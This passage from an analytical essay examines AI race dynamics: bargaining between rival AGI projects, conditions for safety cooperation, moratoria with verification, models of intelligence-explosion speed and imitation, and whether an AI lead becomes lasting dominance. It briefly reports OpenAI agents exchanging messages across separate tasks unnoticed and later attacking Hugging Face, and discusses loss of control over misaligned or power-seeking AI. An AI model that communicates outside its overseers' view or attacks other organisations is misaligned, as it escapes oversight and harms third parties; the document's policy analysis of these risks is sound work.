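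Forethought is very unsure of this conclusion. It puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put that risk at 50 per cent might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of stopping in time. But that would make sense only if the merger made stopping more likely, and Forethought suspects that slowing down would be politically harder for a project created to beat China.

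A coalition of democracies might spread the power more widely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build human-level AI could become, in effect, a world government. This strengthens the case for a democratic coalition with fixed voting shares and a time limit, after which its members would agree on permanent arrangements. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

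Aschenbrenner calls his national project inevitable. He expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to such incidents, according to 凤凰网科技, but he also dismissed the companies' warnings as "a hoax". The period Aschenbrenner named isn't over, but the government has so far done much less than he predicted.

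## The view that rivals should agree before anyone wins

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. The opposite view is that rivals should make a deal earlier, while any of them might still lose. A project that doesn't know whether it will win may prefer a secure share of a safe outcome to a gamble on winning everything, but once it has won, it has much less reason to bargain.

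### While nobody knows who will win

Diminishing returns make a guaranteed share attractive, as in the example of the coin toss for a million units. But projects that value every unit equally can also benefit from a deal if racing is more dangerous than cooperating.

Suppose two projects compete for a prize worth 100. If they race, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If they agree to develop AI carefully and share the result, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Their combined expected value is then 80 if they race and 95 if they agree. If they are evenly matched, each expects 40 from the race, so each gains from any deal that gives it more than about 42 per cent of the prize.

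Rivals with unequal chances of winning can still make a deal, but on different terms. A project with a 90 per cent chance of winning the race expects 72 out of 100 from it, and would want at least 76 per cent of the prize in a deal. Its rival would accept anything above about 8 per cent, so both would gain from an 80–20 split. After a safe victory, however, the loser has nothing left to offer, because the winner already has all 100 and the danger has passed.

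Overconfidence can prevent a deal even before then. If each project thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects 48 from the race. Together they would demand 96, but an agreement is worth only 95. Rivals that keep their best models secret could easily overestimate their chances in this way.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, also argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close together, because a company has more to gain by skipping safety work while its rival keeps its word. A close race therefore makes both a deal and cheating on it more attractive.

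Rivals have reason to start talks early. Several years before the finish, nobody knows who will win, and a month saved by skipping tests probably won't decide the race. It might if two projects are level with six months to go. Early talks would also give rivals time to deal with one another repeatedly. Askell and colleagues say this usually helps cooperation, because each side can build trust and retaliate against cheating. Very fast progress would make the race more like a single encounter.

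### Three dangers at once

The 20 per cent in the example was invented, and the case for agreement depends on how strong the evidence is that racing is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would bring three dangers at once: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI.

At most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race. The race could also lead to war by speeding up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think this could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Because AI is hard to count, two governments could each expect to win a war, and one might not know that the other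 had already hacked its systems.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a country would launch the first strike that Katzke and Futerman feared. For example, politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already lead to a conflict.

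The last danger is that nobody controls the winning AI. A race leaves less time for safety work and draws money and researchers away from it. Secrecy makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn. If several projects must each decide whether a system is safe enough, the least cautious one may decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but an AI can seek power without getting it, and the researchers were giving opinions about something nobody had yet observed.

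Racing harder may improve a country's chance of winning, but it makes war and loss of control over AI more likely. Either would harm the winner as well as the loser, so both countries have a reason to give something up to avoid them.

### Getting more than a promise

Any plan to wait for a winner and then ask it to share faces the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States would want a safety agreement after winning, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

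Rivals could instead ask for protections that start before the result is known, such as shares in one another's projects, inspectors in the data centres or a veto over large training runs. These wouldn't be permanent either, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could throw the inspectors out. The most useful early terms would therefore stop any one party from getting such an advantage alone.

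### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They say that a company cooperates if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. By their reasoning, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance it gives to its rival being careful. The letters a and b are the values of being careful when the rival is careful and when the rival rushes, while c and d are the values of rushing in the same two cases. Each of their five conditions for cooperation changes one of these quantities.

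| Condition | What has to change | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Outside experts check a company's safeguards and publish the results |
| Shared upside | a rises | Hospitals buy more AI from both companies because all the leading models are reliable |
| Low exposure | b rises | A company with long customer contracts can delay a model without losing sales to a rival |
| Low advantage | c falls | The law bans the sale of untested models, so skipping the tests doesn't bring an earlier launch |
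| Shared downside | d falls | Accidents with two rushed models would lead governments to restrict both companies |

Suppose a is 10, b is 0, c is 8 and d is 4. A company should then be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful too. Raising a or b by 2, or lowering c or d by 2, would reduce that threshold to one half. But if c were 12, rushing would be better whatever the rival did, so trusting the rival would not give the company a reason to be careful.

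Companies can help build trust themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Rivals will have more reason to believe these assessors' favorable findings if the assessors are free to publish unfavorable ones. Askell and colleagues expect trust to reinforce itself, as distrust can, because a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back.

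They also admit that their model is too simple. Companies may differ in how careful they are, and one that underestimates a danger may defect without meaning to. For example, Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that in May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed agents working on separate tasks exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant until much later. Some of OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. A rival that had signed a safety agreement with OpenAI would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI had cheated or made a mistake.

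### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI offered in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years.

A leading project that believed this promise would have less reason to cut corners, because OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping if it was careful and stayed ahead. But the promise was one-sided, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival deserved help. The Charter also doesn't cover the case where OpenAI and a rival are both within two years of success, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

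The clause is still formally in place, but OpenAI may not intend to act on it. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required it to use the Charter's principles as a condition of not objecting, according to Delaware News (2025). A memorandum from the California Attorney General (2025) required the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues, however, that the clause doesn't legally bind OpenAI because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

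Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*, a statement published in April. He wrote only that OpenAI expected it would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right about the company's intentions, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the clause unchanged. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it stood by the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

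### Joint projects

Governments could go further and replace the competing projects with one. Rendall and colleagues mention several such proposals, including a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund. The members would pool computing power and researchers and share what the project produced. If they also stopped training their own most advanced models, none would have a separate project to race with.

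The voting rules would be hard to agree on. Each member state has one vote at CERN, a rule that would appeal to countries with little AI of their own but not to a country that supplied most of the chips. Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network, instead gave members votes in proportion to their investment, so the United States had the most. Weighted voting would make it easier for the leader to join, but other countries might refuse for fear of being outvoted, as Stalin did with the Baruch plan.

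A compromise could let the leader block major decisions but require it to win over other members to pass them. For example, the leader could have 40 per cent of the votes, with major decisions needing two-thirds.

Countries could also limit a joint project to safety research. Rendall and colleagues think this might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a method for making AI follow instructions more reliably might also make it more useful to an army, while permissive action links don't make a bomb more powerful.

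### Sharing power between separate projects

States that didn't want to merge their projects could still agree on what a winner would owe the others. Each might guarantee the others' territory and political independence, promise them a fixed share of its income from AI and let them veto especially dangerous uses, such as a weapon that could disarm a nuclear power.

Rivals who reached an agreement would then need a way to enforce it against the winner. One possibility is to make each side depend on something the other controls. For example, two countries might run their most capable model only in data centres that needed a digital key from each of them. Either country could then shut the model down. This arrangement would work only while neither could copy the model or build an equally good one alone.

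Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might itself help countries make binding commitments and monitor arms control. But waiting for this would be unwise, because by the time AI could do it reliably, one country might be too far ahead to need an agreement.

### A moratorium with verification

A moratorium would stop everyone from training AI above some level. The parties might limit the computing power used in a training run, declare their large data centres and admit inspectors to check that nobody exceeded the limit. They would also have to agree on penalties for cheating and on what would end the moratorium, such as a reliable test of whether a model is safe.

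Stopping together would roughly preserve the rivals' current positions. A leader would find this easier to accept than a joint project, which would require it to share its methods. A country that was behind might worry about being kept behind, and would probably want something in return, such as access to the leader's existing models.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, a developer would need less than half a per cent of the original amount after five years. The parties to a moratorium would have to keep lowering their limit on computing power and inspecting smaller data centres, so the moratorium might give them years to prepare but could hardly last forever.

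### Cartels and world governments

An agreement among the leading AI companies could be a cartel, called a safety measure but used to keep prices high and newcomers out. Askell and colleagues accept that competition usually helps customers and that antitrust law rightly forbids price fixing. But they argue that competition can harm the public when accidents hurt people other than the customers. Companies could agree on safety standards and still compete on research, quality and price.

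This is a good defence of a shared safety test but a weaker one of an agreement to slow down. Slowing down would delay new products and protect the leaders' existing ones, as a cartel might, even if the companies sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

Public oversight would help tell the difference. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation: Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and punish failures. A government could also impose the same safety rules on every company, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, but regulation and liability make it expensive for them to neglect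 safety.

A joint international project could become a singleton if its AI surpassed every other system. Supporters can reply that a shared institution with votes and vetoes would be a much better singleton than one company or government. But the staff who ran the AI might ignore the votes, as Forethought warned about a merged Western project, and a misaligned AI could ignore both the staff and the votes.

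Members could reduce this danger by keeping separate teams that can inspect the AI and by giving several countries the power to switch it off. They could also restrict the project to safety research, though the capabilities race would then continue. A moratorium concentrates less power because it stops the most dangerous work instead of giving it all to one institution.

### Outsiders and cheats

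An agreement between the leaders wouldn't bind anyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each project had an independent 1 per cent chance of recklessly building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 52 per cent.

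That overstates the immediate danger, because most small projects can't afford to compete with the leaders. An agreement among the few that can would gain time, and its members could offer outsiders access to AI in return for joining. But outsiders would catch up if the members stopped for long enough, so the agreement would have to add members. Sharing safety methods would give some protection even against projects that refused to join. Rendall and colleagues expect that if one state found a way to align superintelligence and published it, others would probably adopt it.

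A member might also cheat in secret. Inspectors can take some time to catch a violation, as long as they do so before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. If they have a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden project in any three months, they have a 94 per cent chance of finding one that needs a year to succeed, but only a 50 per cent chance if an intelligence explosion lets it succeed in three months. The parties would therefore need much faster inspections by then, or a limit low enough that a cheat would still need a year to overtake them.

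## Whether self-improvement outruns imitation

How soon a cheat, or an honest leader, could get too far ahead to catch depends on how fast AI improves itself and how fast rivals copy the results. Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that once AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes him as one of several industry insiders who expect something similar. But a lead shrinks as rivals copy the leader's advances, so a strong feedback loop in self-improvement isn't enough to make the lead last.

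### The gap as an equation

Let G be the gap between leader and follower in doublings of capability, so that a G of 4 makes the leader 16 times as capable. Suppose the leader's feedback loop widens the gap by a fraction f each month and diffusion narrows it by a fraction d. Then

dG/dt = (f − d)G

If f is 0.10 and d is 0.15, the gap shrinks by 5 per cent a month and halves in about 14 months. If AI then takes over more of the leader's research and f triples to 0.30, while copying stays at the same speed, the gap grows by 15 per cent a month and doubles in under five months. A follower that began with 1/16 of the leader's capability would by then have 1/256.

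These rates are invented, but they show that a moderate change in f can turn a shrinking gap into one that keeps growing if d stays constant. Kokotajlo's review of his own argument depended on a similar comparison between how fast progress accelerates and how fast a leader can hoard ideas.

f measures how much more the leader gains from its loop than the follower gains from its own, not how strong the loop is. If the follower can build or buy AI nearly as good as the leader's, its research speeds up nearly as much, and f stays small even in a very fast intelligence explosion. Because G is measured in doublings, it can rise even if the lead in months stays the same.

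### Returns to research

When AI does all the research, better software produces more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles research effort. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates without new chips. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows, and progress slows.

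The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took six months. It uses the simplest version of the model, in which researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would eventually have to fall, and the size of the explosion depends on when that happens.

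Two papers from the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate r in 2025. Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how software has improved in response to past research effort and concluded that r could well be above 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation of AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten.

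That range for r covers everything from progress that quickly fizzles out to progress faster than in the last row of the table. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software can improve is even less reliable, because it rests on interviews in which people guessed at possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of them accepted that they should have allowed a much wider range for the limits of software, and therefore put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

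A more direct way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do this with an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a threefold gain in efficiency. Staff and experimental computing have each also grown about threefold a year, so the researchers put r at 1, on the boundary.

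Other published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency would give very different values of r. One puts the gain at 3.5 times, and another, which also counts improvements made after the main training run, puts it at ten times. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be 1.1 or 2.1 respectively. A third estimate, of only 1.5 times a year for small models, would give 0.4. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that AI does some of the work, which would lower r. Nobody knows, then, whether r is above or below 1.

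### Whether computing holds the loop back

Even a high r may not produce an explosion if researchers have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. But AI researchers might need fewer experiments, because they could design each one better and learn more from small ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing, and Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion driven by software alone then needs only an r above 1. When σ is below 1, scarce computing eventually caps research effort. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

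To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between people and research computing from 2014 to 2024. If a company shifts heavily towards whichever input gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, which led to an estimate of 2.58 for σ. By this measure, limited computing would not hold back the self-improvement loop.

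Their other model counts the number of experiments rather than the amount of computing power. Testing an idea properly may require training a model close to the size of the best current ones, and those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. Companies were therefore spending a growing share of their money on experiments, the input whose price was rising fastest, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinkers are useless without extra experiments.

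So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments, and the data can't show which they need. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This fixes the number of large experiments, which makes the result based on that number especially doubtful. The true ratio may have been far from a third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true one was constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

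### Whether people hold it back

Human labour could be the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much research a project could do with unlimited computing if people still had to do some of the tasks:

maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another. The formula holds when σ is below 1.

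| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if tasks can't replace each other (σ near 0) | Ceiling if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human capacity | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In the middle column, people who no longer have to do nine-tenths of the work can concentrate on the remaining tenth and finish it ten times as fast. More chips can't take the project past that speed, but an AI that can do some of the remaining tasks can. Automating 99 per cent of the work instead of 90 raises the maximum speed at least tenfold, so a leader whose AI took over the last few human tasks a little earlier than its rival's could extend its lead very suddenly.

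Human review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI may also speed up only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training method with two necessary steps that each use the same amount of computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one step to a tenth, the total falls by only 45 per cent. Even if that step needed none, the total would fall only by half. They call the result a "growth spurt". During a spurt f would be high, but followers could catch up afterwards, so a few months of runaway progress wouldn't prove that the leader had a permanent lead.

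### What the companies measured in 2026

Most of the evidence on the loop's current strength comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index, in which Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, people still supervised the work, and the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That month OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still chose what to work on.

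Several other figures point the same way:

| Measurement | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's productivity with Claude | About 4 times | Staff's own estimates |
| Technical workers' productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
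| How often Claude beat people at choosing the next research step | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |

The fourth row comes from a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Like the third, it shows how much AI the researchers used, not how much they discovered.

Staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic's staff survey had a small sample, and earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated. This matters for the gap too, because f can rise long before humans stop taking part in the research.

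Better scores are more persuasive than surveys, but the scores of a single model can mislead. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* argued from the scores of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Todd pointed out that an unusually large increase in training compute can produce such a jump, and that the company couldn't keep repeating an increase of that size. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly.

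Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop could sustain itself, meaning that capabilities would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply r by the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI and by the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For r to equal 1, each extra point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The score rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The loop therefore fell short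 of r = 1, even using a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

The average gain of 9 per cent per point is less reassuring than it looks. If r is 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7, and 9 per cent exceeds it. The average also doesn't show when the gains came. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth 19 per cent, which is above even the higher threshold. If the real gain was twofold and also came entirely from the last eight points, each would be worth 9 per cent.

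Cunningham and colleagues say the loop appears to be getting stronger. In a note on the work published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration very loose and said they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The 2026 figures probably mean that AI was speeding up research considerably but still needed growing supplies of chips and people to keep progress accelerating. Such a loop can still widen a lead, especially for a project whose better products bring in money for more chips.

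### How fast followers have caught up

So far, imitation has kept the leaders close together. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year passed before another company's model clearly matched it, and no model has been the best for that long since. The turnover of top models overstates how often the lead passes between companies, because a company can replace its own best model.

Another measure is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the capabilities index, estimated in late 2025 that this lag averaged about three months. In 2024 it had estimated roughly a year, using a different method. Some open-weight models may do better on tests than in real work, so the real gap may be larger. Their makers also do plenty of original research, so the lag doesn't measure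 copying alone.

A steady gap is also not enough to tell how strong diffusion is. Leaders make some discoveries without AI, and these add to the gap however small it is. Suppose they add 0.15 doublings a month and d is 0.15. Without feedback, the gap settles at one doubling, where diffusion removes as much each month as discovery adds. It settles at three doublings if f is 0.10 and at 15 if f is 0.14. If f is 0.15, it never settles. AI did little of the research in the past few years, so the close competition of that period is good evidence that d was above zero, but much weaker evidence that d is large enough to keep the gap steady if AI does more of the research.

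### The channels of imitation

Followers learn a good deal from hints. Just knowing that an approach works saves them from spending money on others that don't. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, hire its staff or steal its files. If AI did the research, the leader could prevent most of this. It could stop publishing and keep its best model for internal use, which would leave rivals with no outputs to train on. Rivals could still steal its files, but they couldn't hire or bribe its AI researchers, as Bostrom points out.

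However, a project that closes the channels to keep its work secret gives up revenue and, as Hanson and Christiano argued, other people's ideas. An industry that shares its improvements could accelerate even if no single project's self-improvement loop was strong enough on its own.

AI should make copying easier as well. Anthropic describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the test's range fifteen months later. A follower with such a system could check far more published ideas than its staff could. That raises d as long as someone publishes, but it doesn't help a follower copy a leader that keeps its code private.

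Even perfect copying may not help a follower that is short of chips. Recent research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss suggests that many improvements in AI methods pay off mainly in very large training runs. They give an extreme version as a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing used for training. If the leader's A and T are both 100, its capability is 10,000. A rival with a T of 10 that steals all the leader's methods gets only 100, the same as it would have with an A of 10. But better methods would also add nothing to the leader's capability until it bought more chips. This pattern may not last, because developers have had little reason to look for methods that work with less computing while they could keep buying more.

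### Why public lags may mislead

Comparisons of released models don't account for how long their makers had them before release. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, say that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. Willison noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI agents rose steeply in late July 2026. He guessed that staff had just got the model released in September as GPT-6 Astra, which would have given them a head start of about five weeks.

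If the leader and follower hold their models back for equally long, the lag between their public releases matches the real one. But suppose the leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and the follower releases an equally good one three months after that release, as soon as it is ready. The public sees a lag of three months when the real one is seven. If progress speeds up fourfold, the leader's four months of private use would bring as much progress as 16 months used to. Fist and Khan worry that the delay could then give one company a great advantage in cyber operations or persuasion.

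All the data on lags also come from a time when people did most of the research. They spread ideas by moving between companies, talking at conferences and publishing papers to build their reputations. A three-month lag under those conditions doesn't show how long it would take to catch a leader whose researchers were AIs. It might take longer, because ideas no longer spread in those ways, or hardly any time, because the follower's own AI was a few months from the same breakthrough.

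### What would settle the matter

Better measurements of f would start with data from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their software efficiency improves, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most informative experiment would give randomly chosen research teams a newer model than the rest and compare how much each group achieves. To find out whether computing is the bottleneck, a company could randomly vary the chips and staff that teams receive, or, much more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the chips or twice the staff.

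Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking capital's share of research spending, among other measures. A falling share for human labour would suggest that AI was replacing researchers, though it wouldn't show that progress was any faster. Outsiders can watch the price of renting computing power, which Todd notes might be trending upwards. That price should rise if better software makes each chip more valuable faster than factories can make new ones, but ordinary customer demand could also raise it.

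Hardly anyone measures d directly. Doing so would require the dates on which each company's internal models first reached a given level, not the dates of release. If the leaders' research sped up while the lag between those dates stayed the same or shrank, imitation would be keeping up, whatever happened to the ratio of their capabilities. If the lag in months grew over several generations of models, even as AI did more of the followers' research too, the evidence would favor Yudkowsky's side. Tracking the lag after a leader stopped publishing or kept a model private would also help, by testing whether the channels matter as much as people suppose.

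These observations may come too late. *When AI Builds AI*, from the American policy research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that public evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. A company that was pulling ahead would have good commercial reasons to release less.

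## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

A project whose AI was far ahead of every rival's would not yet own most of the world's wealth, and other states could still refuse its demands. To dominate them permanently, it would have to outgrow or overpower them, and they would have some time to respond.

### Growth that speeds up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. A country that produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output would have a decisive strategic advantage, and it might reach that share without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

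In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially. When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the larger one stays the same number of times bigger. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.) He illustrates this with the equation

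Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size and t is the time in years. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so the larger of two economies always grows faster. Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies start at 1.2 and 1.0.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

After eight years and four months the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into some limit.

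The lead in time doesn't change, because the smaller economy follows the same path 20 months behind. If the larger economy hit a limit at a size of 30 and stopped growing, the smaller one would reach the same size 20 months later. Whether the leader's dominance lasts therefore depends on what it can do in those 20 months to stop the follower from catching up.

### Trade, copying and precedent

The equation treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded freely without it, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow the rest.

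He thinks the United States could plausibly reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (If the United States starts with a quarter of world output, an eightfold rise in the ratio of its output to everyone else's gives 73 per cent. The share itself can't rise eightfold, because it would exceed 100 per cent.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

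Stopping trade is harder than the equation suggests, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third everywhere. A country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, so it could threaten to stop trading and demand terms that let it keep outgrowing the others. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. If its economy was doubling every few weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance.

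Davidson isn't convinced by this objection, but his answer assumes that both sides suffer equally. How much each side loses depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace. If a country with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would be level.

The objection he takes most seriously is that other countries could catch up by copying the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A leader in AI could guard its discoveries more closely, but it could hardly prevent another country from buying one of its robots and reverse-engineering it.

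The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad, because superintelligent AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American company's AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

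To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson doubts that it would do so just to outgrow other democracies, but it might if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI to run the economy. The United States and its allies might also extend their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson thinks a sufficiently determined and well-coordinated leader could probably outgrow the rest, but he is unsure whether any leader would try.

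Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear that some of the others might later outgrow them, much as Bostrom's conspirators might fear being shut out. He thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### Whether copying would speed up too

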